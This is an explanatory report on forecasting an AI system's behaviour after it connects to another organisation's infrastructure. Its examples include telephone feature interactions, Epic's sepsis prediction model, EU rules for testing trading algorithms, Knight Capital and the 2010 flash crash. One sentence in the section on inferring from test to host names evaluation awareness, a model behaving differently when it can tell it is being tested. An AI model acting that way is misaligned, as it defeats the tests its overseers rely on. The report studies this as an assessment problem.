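# Predicting how an AI system will behave once connected to another organisation's infrastructure

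## What a pre-connection assessment claims, and what connection changes

Suppliers, the organisations that build or provide AI systems, usually test a system before anyone connects it to a hospital's records, a bank's payment network or a company's code. The tests take place away from the infrastructure the system will act on. The host, the organisation whose infrastructure it is, has to predict from those tests what the system will do once connected. Telephone engineers faced a similar problem decades before AI agents existed.

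Call waiting tells a subscriber who is already on the phone that someone else is ringing. Call forwarding on busy sends any call that meets an engaged line to another number. Each feature works on its own, but they conflict when a subscriber has both and a second call arrives during the first. The exchange can forward the new call or sound the waiting tone, and either choice stops the other feature from working. *Feature Interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2002) points out that the subscriber loses something either way. *Feature Interactions* (2014), the report of a Dagstuhl computer science seminar, treats this as the standard example and adds that the exchange may enter an undefined state, because neither feature's specification covers the choice.

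This is an interaction effect, meaning behaviour that appears when two systems operate together but that neither shows when tested alone. Such effects can be helpful. *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) lists several that are, such as a personal phone directory that replaces an incoming number with the caller's name. They can also arise between settings that belong to different people. Suppose Alice bars her line from calling Carol, and Bob forwards his calls to Carol when he is busy. Alice rings Bob and reaches Carol, even though both sets of settings are correct. *Hybrid solutions to the feature interaction problem* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2003) addresses features that come from rival firms that cannot or will not exchange information.

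Testing every combination is rarely an option. Twenty features make 190 pairs and more than a million possible subsets.

### Agents, and the moment of connection

Some of the AI systems that organisations connect are fixed predictors, such as a model that scores patients for risk, but many of the newer ones are agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides an agent into three parts. A language model plans the next step. The harness, a program around the model, turns the model's output into an action and feeds the outcome back as new input. The scaffold is further software that supplies tools, such as a database query or a payment form. The agent plans, acts, observes the result and repeats. A purchasing agent for hospitals might write out an order for forty boxes of gloves, pass it to an ordering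 tool, and then plan its next step based on whether it receives a confirmation number or an error.

Because of that dependence, a test of the model alone shows little about the agent. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report from the same institute, goes further, arguing that anyone who rewords the prompt or adds a tool is in effect testing a different agent.

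An AI system is connected once it can read from, write to or act on the host organisation's live systems. Until then, it runs in a test environment, which may be a replica of the host's systems, a simulation or an isolated network. A pre-connection assessment is any test, analysis or forecast completed before connection.

Connection changes the data a system handles and usually widens its permissions. The host's patients, customers or documents are not the ones in the test set. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) cites research on pneumonia detection in which performance varied between hospitals and models could exploit information specific to one hospital. An agent that had three tools in the test may have thirty at the host, and testing with only a few tools can fail to reveal that an agent cannot choose when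 and how to use them.

Tools also respond differently after connection. Live services stall, return errors and show pop-ups, while test environments have their own obstacles, such as limits on time or steps. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites cybersecurity tests in which scores kept rising as agents processed more text, up to 50 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A test with a lower cap would understate what the same agent can do without one. An assessment can therefore overestimate or underestimate an agent's capabilities, and underestimating is worse when the capability is dangerous.

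Connection also brings the system into contact with the host's other automated systems. In one of Zave's telephone cases, a conference server calls Alice at a number with a "find me" feature, which plays a recording asking the caller to wait while it searches for her. The server mistakes the recording for a human answer, prompts for a PIN, gets none and hangs up before Alice can pick up. *Icebergs in the Clouds* (2012) describes the same risk among cloud services, where each company's software adjusts to its neighbours' behaviour and the adjustments can form a loop that no single company can see.

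A system's results also depend on the people who use it. Mukundan and colleagues report an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 participants worked through ten medical scenarios. The language models did well when tested alone, but participants who used them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than a control group using its usual resources. This was partly because participants using the models gave them incomplete information and did not always follow good advice.

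The last change is scale. An error rate of 0.1 per cent means one wrong order in a test of 1,000, but 50 a day at a host that handles 50,000 orders daily. Agents can also act faster than staff can review their actions, and many copies of one agent will repeat the same flaw.

### The inference from test to host

Every pre-connection assessment leads to the inference that because behaviour B occurred at rate p in test environment T, it will occur at about rate p at host H. The rate may be a measured figure or only a word such as "rare". A result's external validity is the degree to which it holds in settings other than the one where it was found. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) breaks this down into variation in persons, settings, treatments and outcomes, and advises readers to treat a single study as evidence about one configuration.

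A little arithmetic shows what the inference needs. Any overall rate is an average over situations:

rate of B at H = sum, over all situations s, of (share of s at H) × (rate of B in s at H)

The same holds for T. Except by coincidence, the two totals agree only if both the shares and the rates within each situation agree. An agent that answers letters might get 1 per cent of routine letters and 10 per cent of complaints wrong. Its error rate is 1.45 per cent on a test set with 5 per cent complaints. At a host with 30 per cent complaints, the same agent's error rate is 3.7 per cent. A host that knows its own mix can correct for this before connection. For open-ended conversation, Mukundan and colleagues doubt that anyone can know the mix in advance, because what users type next depends on the model's last reply.

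The shares must therefore match, and so must the rates within each situation, which requires several further conditions. The tools, data and responses in the test environment must resemble those in live use. Developers can partly quantify this resemblance, called environment fidelity. The host must receive the agent that the supplier tested, and that agent must not change afterwards. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), a study of one deployed agent, found that performance changed without a recorded software release, so an unchanged version history did not show that old results still held. It also found that changes in who did the scoring had hidden a real improvement, so B must be measured the same way throughout. The model must also behave the same way when it can tell that it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. Finally, nothing at the host may react to the system in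 a way that was absent from the test environment.

No assessor can establish all of this. Mukundan and colleagues want regulators to require explicit boundaries instead (which tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions), with evidence linking the tests to those boundaries. Reid and colleagues, in the 2025 report, propose a cruder method borrowed from engineering, which is to multiply the failure rate seen in simulation by a safety factor n, with a larger n where the simulation is less trustworthy. This is sensible for failures that occurred in the simulation, but it does not account for those that did not.

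### Two sound systems that fail together

In an invented example, the hospital purchasing agent resends an order if no confirmation arrives within two seconds. The agent's supplier tests it on 10,000 orders, using a stand-in for the ordering system that always answers within one second. Ten orders, or 0.1 per cent, come out wrong. The host has tested its real ordering system on 10,000 orders from human clerks, who press the button once and wait. Ten of these also come out wrong. The real system answers most requests at once but takes three seconds for the 4.8 per cent that need a credit check, a delay its specification allows. It books every request it receives as a new order.

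Once the two systems are connected, the agent resends every slow order, and the host books each one at least twice. These duplicates and the faults each system already had make about 5 per cent of orders wrong.

The old faults could account for at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 percentage points of that figure, even if they never coincided. The other 4.8 points come from the double order, which occurred in neither test. More tests of the same sort would not reveal it. Ten failures in 10,000 put the agent's own failure rate between roughly 0.05 and 0.18 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, and a million further orders would only narrow that range. A more suspicious tester might slow the stand-in down, but the agent would then resend the order, as designed, and the tester would mark the result correct unless they also knew how the host books orders. Someone on the host's side could submit the same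 order twice, see two bookings and find nothing wrong, because wards do sometimes want two lots of gloves. To recognise the failure, a person must know both that the agent resends an order when the reply is slow and that the host books each submission as a separate order.

Covering the overall rate would have taken a safety factor of 50, and neither test result would have led anyone to choose 50. The observed rate for the double order was zero, so multiplying it by any safety factor would still give zero.

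*Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) describes a real fault with a similar mechanism, involving two programs that each behaved correctly by their own specifications. Flink, which processes data, requested the units of computing capacity it needed from YARN, which allocates them, every 500 milliseconds. YARN took longer than that to fill large requests, so Flink requested the missing units again on top of the new ones, until the total passed 4,000 and overloaded YARN.

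Tang and colleagues found failures of this type behind 11 of 55 public incident reports (20 per cent) from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, with a median duration of 106 minutes. Cloud companies tend to publish reports only on their most severe incidents, so this is not the share of all outages. The reports also gave so little detail that the researchers had to use judgement in classifying them. Even so, 20 per cent is high for a fault that ordinary testing within each system misses.

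### Three reasons for a miss

A system may do something at the host that its assessment did not forecast for one of three reasons. The simplest is that nobody tested the situation. For example, the purchasing agent may never have been given an order for a discontinued product. The second is that the supplier tested the situation in an environment that did not match the host's. The stand-in might have returned an error for discontinued products, whereas the live system substitutes another brand without notice. The third is that the behaviour did not exist until the systems interacted, as with the double order.

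An investigator can often find out why a system failed after connection by rerunning the failed case in the test environment. If the system fails there too, the test set had a gap, which more cases will narrow. If it passes there but fails when given the responses that the host's tools actually returned, the test environment was at fault and needs to replicate the host more closely. If it fails only when the host's own software is running, the failure is an interaction effect.

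An unfaithful test environment and an interaction effect can overlap. A replica with the host's delays and bookkeeping would have exposed the double order, so one could blame the test environment for missing it. But that replica would have to contain a working copy of the host's ordering system, so testing against it would already mean testing two systems together. Suppliers often cannot build such a replica. *Icebergs in the Clouds* notes that cloud companies regard the relevant details as trade secrets. Reid and colleagues' 2026 report, which sorts deployments into three tiers by how much governance the organisations share, finds that no participant can accurately simulate another organisation's agents from outside.

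### Ways to improve the forecast

The methods differ mainly in how much of the host they include. Validation at the host runs the finished system on the host's own data and compares its output with what happened there. Conformance testing checks the system against fixed technical rules it must meet before connecting. Replay of past use gives a new model recorded conversations or tasks and counts what it does. Hazard analysis does not require a running system. Analysts start from the accidents they want to prevent and work back to the actions that could cause them.

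Staged connection gives a system access in small, monitored steps that the host can reverse. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues recommend this approach, starting with simulation and moving through an isolated trial and a limited pilot to full use. They caution that close human supervision during a pilot can hide problems that appear once the supervisors step back.

In a joint evaluation, two or more organisations run their systems together before or during live use. Tang and colleagues tried the technical part of this, testing two systems together, on Spark and Hive, two established data programs that many companies run side by side. They found 15 new discrepancies between the programs, nine of which the developers have acknowledged.

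## A sepsis prediction model moved into new hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but doctors often cannot recognise sepsis while it is developing. In 2018 Epic Systems, a company that supplies electronic health records, released a model to identify patients with sepsis sooner.

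The Epic Sepsis Model is a fixed predictor, not an agent. It uses a weighted sum of the data staff have entered in a patient's record, including vital signs, laboratory results and medication orders, to give a score from 0 to 100. It recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes throughout the patient's stay. Staff can receive an alert when the score reaches a threshold that the hospital chooses. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

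Epic built the model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, then supplied it as part of its record software. That software covers 54 per cent of US patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported that about 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, had the model by 2021. Nearly all of these customers had contributed no patient data to its development.

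### Measuring accuracy

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical centre. For every 1,000 stays, 66 involved sepsis, and the model's score reached the alert threshold in 181. Only 22 of those 181 stays involved sepsis.

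Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a model flags, here 22 of 66, or 33 per cent. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, here 22 of 181, or 12 per cent, so staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the disease is. If a hospital had 20 cases per 1,000 stays, and the model flagged patients with and without sepsis at the same rates as in Michigan, only about 4 per cent of flagged patients would have sepsis.

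Both measures change with the alert threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 9 and 4, and three without it score 7, 5 and 2. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.67. Random scores would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

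### The test at Michigan Medicine

Wong and colleagues studied adults admitted between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a stay as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if it had a diagnostic code for sepsis plus two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction that appeared within six hours of one another. They then compared these cases with the model's scores before onset.

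The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold of 6, it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67 per cent) and flagged 18 per cent of all stays.

The move to a new hospital may not explain the whole gap, because Epic had defined sepsis and its onset differently. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic's developers identified sepsis from billing records and set its onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan researcher, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not clinically meaningful. The definition could matter a good deal. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite another hospital that tested the original model using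 diagnostic codes and found an AUC of 0.83.

Epic replied in a statement to TechTarget that clinicians recognise many septic patients unaided and that the model is meant to find the harder cases. It pointed to 183 patients flagged by the model in the Michigan data who had not received timely antibiotics. It also objected that the study had not allowed for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model.

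The model flagged 183 sepsis patients whom staff had not treated in time, but it missed many more like them. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, 60 per cent of the 1,709 patients the model missed received timely antibiotics anyway. The other 680 or so had neither an alert nor prompt treatment. The model therefore flagged about one in five of the roughly 870 patients whom staff did not treat in time. To find those 183, staff would have had to check 6,971 flagged stays.

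### How a doctor's suspicion enters the score

Suppose a patient on a ward develops a fever. A doctor suspects infection and orders a blood culture, a lactate test (which can show that tissues are short of oxygen) and antibiotics. Antibiotics are one of the model's inputs, so its score rises at the next calculation. An hour later, the patient's results meet the formal criteria for sepsis. A researcher who compares the score with the time of onset will see that it was high before onset and count this as a success, even though the doctor had ordered treatment before the score rose.

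Researchers call this label leakage because the inputs contain information about the answer. The leakage makes the model's accuracy depend on the host's workflow. An antibiotic order is a strong clue in a hospital where doctors prescribe early and selectively, but a weaker one where most surgical patients get antibiotics as a precaution. Where staff are slow to suspect sepsis, the clue arrives late, although an early warning would be most useful there.

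Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how much the model relied on such traces. They recalculated its accuracy on 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine between 2018 and 2020, using progressively earlier cut-offs.

| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
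| Only those before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before staff ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85 per cent of sepsis cases, staff had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. The model's scores from before any such order ranked patients no better than chance. Excluding scores made after a blood culture order, which often indicates strong suspicion of sepsis, cut the AUC to 0.53, while excluding those made after an order for fluids left it at 0.61.

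Leakage is only part of the explanation, since any model has less data early in a stay. The typical record held 22 clinical orders when staff first acted and 79 when the patient met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, leaving out clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. The shortage of early data may therefore account for more than half of the drop in Epic's model, which in either case gave little help to doctors who did not yet suspect sepsis.

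### Different hospitals, different results

The model also performed poorly at hospitals other than Michigan's. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model performed worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other conditions in very ill patients. A host with sicker patients than the supplier's test sites should therefore expect lower accuracy, even if its staff work the same way.

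*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled three studies, including the nine-hospital one, and found an average AUC of 0.65. Chance explains almost none of the variation between results (the index of heterogeneity was 99.7 per cent). Because the results vary this much, the average is a poor forecast for any one hospital.

Results can also change within one hospital. Michigan paused the model's alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses reported getting too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021) suggests that the change in patients may have made the model less accurate, but adds that even accurate alerts can disrupt a hospital short of resources. Staff could not have learned of either problem from a validation done in 2019.

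### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaces the weighted sum with a large set of decision trees, uses the Sepsis-3 clinical definition of sepsis, and lets each hospital retrain the model on its own past patients. Its inputs still include medication and procedures, so clinicians' actions can influence the score.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned the model locally. To compare the systems fairly, the researchers found the threshold at which the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases at each site.

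| Health system | AUC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases without a usable early score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version outperformed the original at every site. Its accuracy also held up much better than the original's when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. On those scores, its AUCs ranged from 0.80 to 0.90, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests. Only Oregon fell within Epic's range, although Emory and MetroHealth were above it.

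Even after local tuning, one site's threshold did not work at another. Michigan would catch far fewer than 60 per cent of its cases if it adopted Emory's threshold of 37. The last column of the table also depends on workflow. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour until a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. The number excluded depends partly on how quickly a hospital draws and processes blood.

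Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained copy of the model at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system in 2024. It scored live patients, but staff did not see the results. Over 198,494 encounters, its AUC was 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition, slightly better than Epic's figures, and 0.85 and 0.94 under two other standard definitions. Excluding scores from after staff had ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics made little difference, but excluding those from after the first lactate order reduced the Sepsis-3 AUC to 0.75. At a balanced threshold, the model flagged 21 per cent of encounters, and about one in nine of those involved sepsis.

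Three Tufts Medicine hospitals ran the untuned version silently, with less favourable results. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, analysed 31,951 stays in two ways. The model had an AUC of 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when they checked recent scores every hour against what happened in the next eight hours. The hourly analysis also found 24 false alerts for every true one.

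Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual method overstates the model's accuracy. For patients with sepsis, it considers only the hours before onset, so earlier false alarms aren't counted. Patients without sepsis also tend to leave sooner, which gives the model less time to flag them wrongly. The hourly figure is also imperfect, because it depends on the time windows the researchers choose. Wong and colleagues (2026) and Dutta and colleagues also assessed individual predictions, over periods of 4 to 12 hours, and found AUCs between 0.75 and 0.86. Local tuning may explain some of the difference, but none of the three studies compared tuned and untuned copies on the same patients.

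Epic told TechTarget in 2026 that most of the critical studies concerned its first-generation models and that it already advises customers to validate and customise locally (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*). That is fair for the revised model, but by Epic's count in August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the original, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version.

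A similar dispute has since begun over Epic's separate sepsis model for children. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* reported that the model missed 64 per cent of 189 sepsis cases at eight New York emergency departments. Epic replied that the researchers' criteria for sepsis differed from the model's, and that each organisation validates and configures the model for its own patients.

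### What a test on past records leaves out

Validating the model at the host hospital directly tests its external validity. It can show that local patients are sicker than the supplier's, that local records arrive later, or that the suggested threshold would produce more alerts than the staff can handle. With a cut-off like Kamran and colleagues', it can also show whether the model identifies patients before the doctors do. A silent run goes further than a test on old records because the model has to work with data as they arrive.

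In both kinds of test, nobody responds to the alerts. Once the alerts are live, a nurse who sees one may call a doctor, who orders a culture and antibiotics as a precaution. Under Sepsis-3, that combination is evidence of suspected infection, so a patient whose organs are failing for some other reason may now count as a sepsis case, and the alert may count as correct. Conversely, if an alert leads to treatment that prevents organ damage, the patient may never meet the criteria, and the alert will look false.

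Wong and colleagues acknowledge that live alerts may have inflated their 2026 results. It is somewhat reassuring that they found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates after the new version went live. But all four health systems were already using alerts from the original model, so the comparison could not show what happens when a hospital first introduces alerts.

Staff may also start to ignore frequent alerts, or become less watchful when none appears. Many hospitals mute repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff. Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute and found that the hourly AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later, correct ones. A simulation cannot reproduce how nurses respond to the alerts that remain.

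The benefit to patients is equally hard to forecast from accuracy alone. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that the sepsis model had improved outcomes. In that study, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44 per cent after the original version's alerts began. However, the study identified cases from billing codes, and greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to record milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if the alerts saved no one.

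Evidence on a different Epic score shows how much patient outcomes can depend on how staff respond. RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, linked Epic's Deterioration Index to automatic alerts for its rapid response teams. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%* reports that the teams then attended patients in 37.5 per cent of high-risk stays, up from 25.3 per cent, and that the death rate in this group fell from 23.1 to 18.6 per cent. Other changes in care may have contributed to the fall. A silent run could have tested the scores' accuracy, but not the effect of sending teams to more patients.

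## Trading algorithms that must be tested before they connect to an exchange

Epic advises hospitals to validate its sepsis model on their own patients, but each hospital decides whether to do so. EU law requires a similar check in financial markets, where a firm must test a trading algorithm against an exchange's system before deploying it there.

A trading algorithm is a program that sets at least one feature of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity. Professional trading without such programs is now the exception, according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator. In this field, the trading firm is the supplier and the exchange is the host.

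Trading firms and trading venues, meaning exchanges and other platforms that match buyers with sellers, are subject to separate European Commission rules that have applied since January 2018. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) covers the firms, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) covers the venues.

### What a conformance test checks

Conformance testing checks whether a firm's software communicates correctly with a particular venue. The software must submit, change and cancel orders, and process the venue's price data. It must work as expected with the venue's matching logic, the rules that decide which buyer trades with which seller. It must also handle a lost connection or data feed, limits on how many messages it can send, suspended securities, and trading that stops and restarts during the day.

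Suppose an algorithm sends an order to buy 100 shares at €10, and the venue's test system has only 60 for sale at that price. The algorithm should record 60 shares bought and 40 still on order. The tester then cuts the connection, and the venue cancels the remaining order under its rules. If the algorithm reconnects and still counts those 40 shares as on order, it fails the test.

A test like this could have caught the double order in the hospital example, provided the host's test system replied as slowly as its live one.

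Venues must provide a system for testing algorithms, with knowledgeable staff and a representative range of securities, and firms must use it. Firms must repeat the test before they materially update an algorithm and when the venue materially changes its own system. The venue gives the results only to the firm concerned, so other firms on the market do not learn how the algorithm performed.

The Commission says conformance testing covers the "most basic elements" of a member's system, so an algorithm can pass and still follow a ruinous strategy.

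### Testing for disorderly markets

Separate rules cover an algorithm's trading strategy. Under the Commission's regulation for firms, the algorithm must not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. It must keep working in stressed markets, and the firm must be able to switch it off where necessary. Neither regulation sets a numerical threshold for disorder, such as a maximum fall in price.

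Firms must test their algorithms in an environment separate from their live systems. They can build their own or use one from a venue or software vendor. Venues must offer either a simulation that reproduces the live market as realistically as possible, including disorderly conditions, or test symbols, which are dummy securities that firms can trade without real money. Test symbols are probably the weaker option, because the only other traders are firms running their own tests, and they have no reason to panic as traders in a live market might.

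The firm then certifies to the venue that it has tested the algorithm and explains how. The Commission states that venues need not check whether the method was adequate or what the test found. A venue can therefore rely on the firm's certification for disorderly markets, whereas conformance tests take place on the venue's own system. One likely reason for the difference is that a venue knows exactly how its order system should respond, but has no comparable standard for how a strategy should behave in a crash.

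Firms must also run a yearly stress test to check that their systems can handle twice their highest volumes of messages and trades from the previous six months. Venues must have capacity for twice their highest number of messages per second in the previous five years. Like the safety factor that Reid and colleagues proposed for agents, this doubling allows only for more of a known problem, so a system could pass the stress test and still send the wrong orders.

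As well as testing, the Commission requires a firm to set limits before deployment on the number of securities an algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it takes, and the number of venues it uses. The Commission recommends cautious limits and closer monitoring when an algorithm is introduced, even if it has already run successfully on another venue. This controlled deployment is a form of staged connection. Firms also need a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders.

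### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital Americas was a US broker that accounted for about 10 per cent of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, a software fault caused it to buy and sell billions of dollars' worth of shares, and it lost more than $460 million. The main public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

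The fault was in SMARS, a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. SMARS contained an old function called Power Peg, which counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 its engineers moved the counting step to another part of the program. They did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer have stopped when an order was complete.

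In July 2012 Knight updated SMARS for a new retail trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The engineers reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to an order, that had once activated Power Peg. They intended to delete Power Peg so that the flag would activate the new function. Knight installed the update over several days from 27 July, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked that the installation was complete.

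When the retail programme opened on 1 August, seven servers handled its orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market after it had filled the customers' requests. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own.

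The incident also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

Knight missed a warning before the market opened at 9:30, when an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Later, while trying to stop the problem, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then began running Power Peg too.

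### Which test would have caught it?

The EU rules came later and would not have covered Knight's US business. If they had applied, a conformance test of the new code would probably have found nothing, since the code worked on seven servers. Even the eighth server sent orders that exchanges could read, accept and fill.

Separating the test environment from the live one would not have helped either, because it protects the market from experiments and this fault existed only on a live server. Repeated tests of the complete update would not have shown engineers that one server lacked it. A stress test would also have missed the fault unless someone had run it on that server with the reused flag switched on.

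The best opportunity to find the fault was in 2005. The SEC concluded that retesting Power Peg then could have revealed that it no longer counted its trades. EU firms must now retest an algorithm after a substantial update, but this rule would have helped Knight only if someone had treated a function unused for two years as part of the update.

The SEC suggested a much simpler remedy for the missed server, a written procedure requiring someone to double-check the installation. EU firms must have a designated person review any material change to their live trading systems before it is made. A review of the plan alone would have missed the error, because the plan was to update all eight servers.

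Limits on live trading would have been the most useful safeguard once the fault was active. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not linked it to any control that could block orders. The final positions totalled $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. A working limit could have stopped the trading within moments, though it would not have predicted the fault. The kill functionality in the EU rules would have done less by itself, because it cancels orders still waiting to be filled, and Knight's were being filled almost as fast as SMARS sent them.

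Knight lost money because the system it connected was not the one its engineers thought they had installed. The loss was not an interaction effect, since the exchanges behaved normally and the eighth server would have sent the same endless orders to a test system that filled them.

Knight had also assessed its own controls the year before and judged them adequate. Its reviewers had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of market access.

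### The crash of 6 May 2010

In the US market crash of May 6, 2010, the trading programs involved largely did what their owners had designed them to do. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, reconstructs the crash from trading records.

Share prices were already falling that afternoon when, at 2:32 p.m. New York time, a large investment fund began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-Mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The fund had set a program to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size by the fund had taken more than five hours.

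Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade rapidly and seldom hold many contracts for long. They built up a combined holding of about 3,300 contracts, then began selling. Few other buyers were left, so these firms increasingly traded with one another. In 14 seconds, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's trading volume in that time, but their combined holding grew by only about 200.

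Those trades still counted towards the market's volume, which the fund's program used to set how fast it sold. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, for example, the program's target for the next minute would be about 1,800. If the high-frequency traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until volume doubled, the target would rise to 3,600, although nobody wanted to buy more. The E-Mini's price fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes.

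A conformance test would not have detected this. The fund's program could read the exchange's volume figures and submit valid sell orders, which is what such a test would have checked. The high-frequency traders' programs could place and cancel orders and track their holdings. The harmful pattern appeared only when these programs traded together in a falling market with few other buyers.

A test for disorderly markets might have done better, depending on how realistic it was. If the fund had run its program on recorded data from an earlier crash, the program would have sold 9 per cent of the recorded volume, as intended, but the recorded prices could not have fallen any further in response. A more advanced simulation could make prices react to orders, but to reproduce this crash it would also need realistic versions of the other firms' programs. No single firm has those, and competitors have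 good reason not to share them.

A few days of normal live trading would not have given much warning either. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the E-Mini's detailed trading records, found that high-frequency traders behaved on 6 May much as they had over the previous three days, and concluded that they did not cause the crash. This fits the regulators' account, in which familiar trading behaviour had a different effect because a very large seller was present and most buyers had withdrawn. That account may be incomplete, however. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel.

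### The five-second pause

The fall in the E-Mini ended when the exchange's software automatically stopped trading for five seconds. Duffy (2010), the executive chairman of CME Group, which runs the exchange, told the US Senate that the pause was triggered when the price dropped 12.75 points, or about 1.2 per cent, in roughly half a second as several traders sold a total of 1,100 contracts. The gap between the best offers to buy and sell, normally 0.25 points, also widened briefly to 6.5.

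When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover. The CFTC and SEC found that selling pressure eased and buying interest increased during the five-second pause, though one event cannot prove that the pause was responsible for the recovery. The exchange only had to detect an abnormal price movement, without knowing what any firm's program was doing or predicting how the programs would interact.

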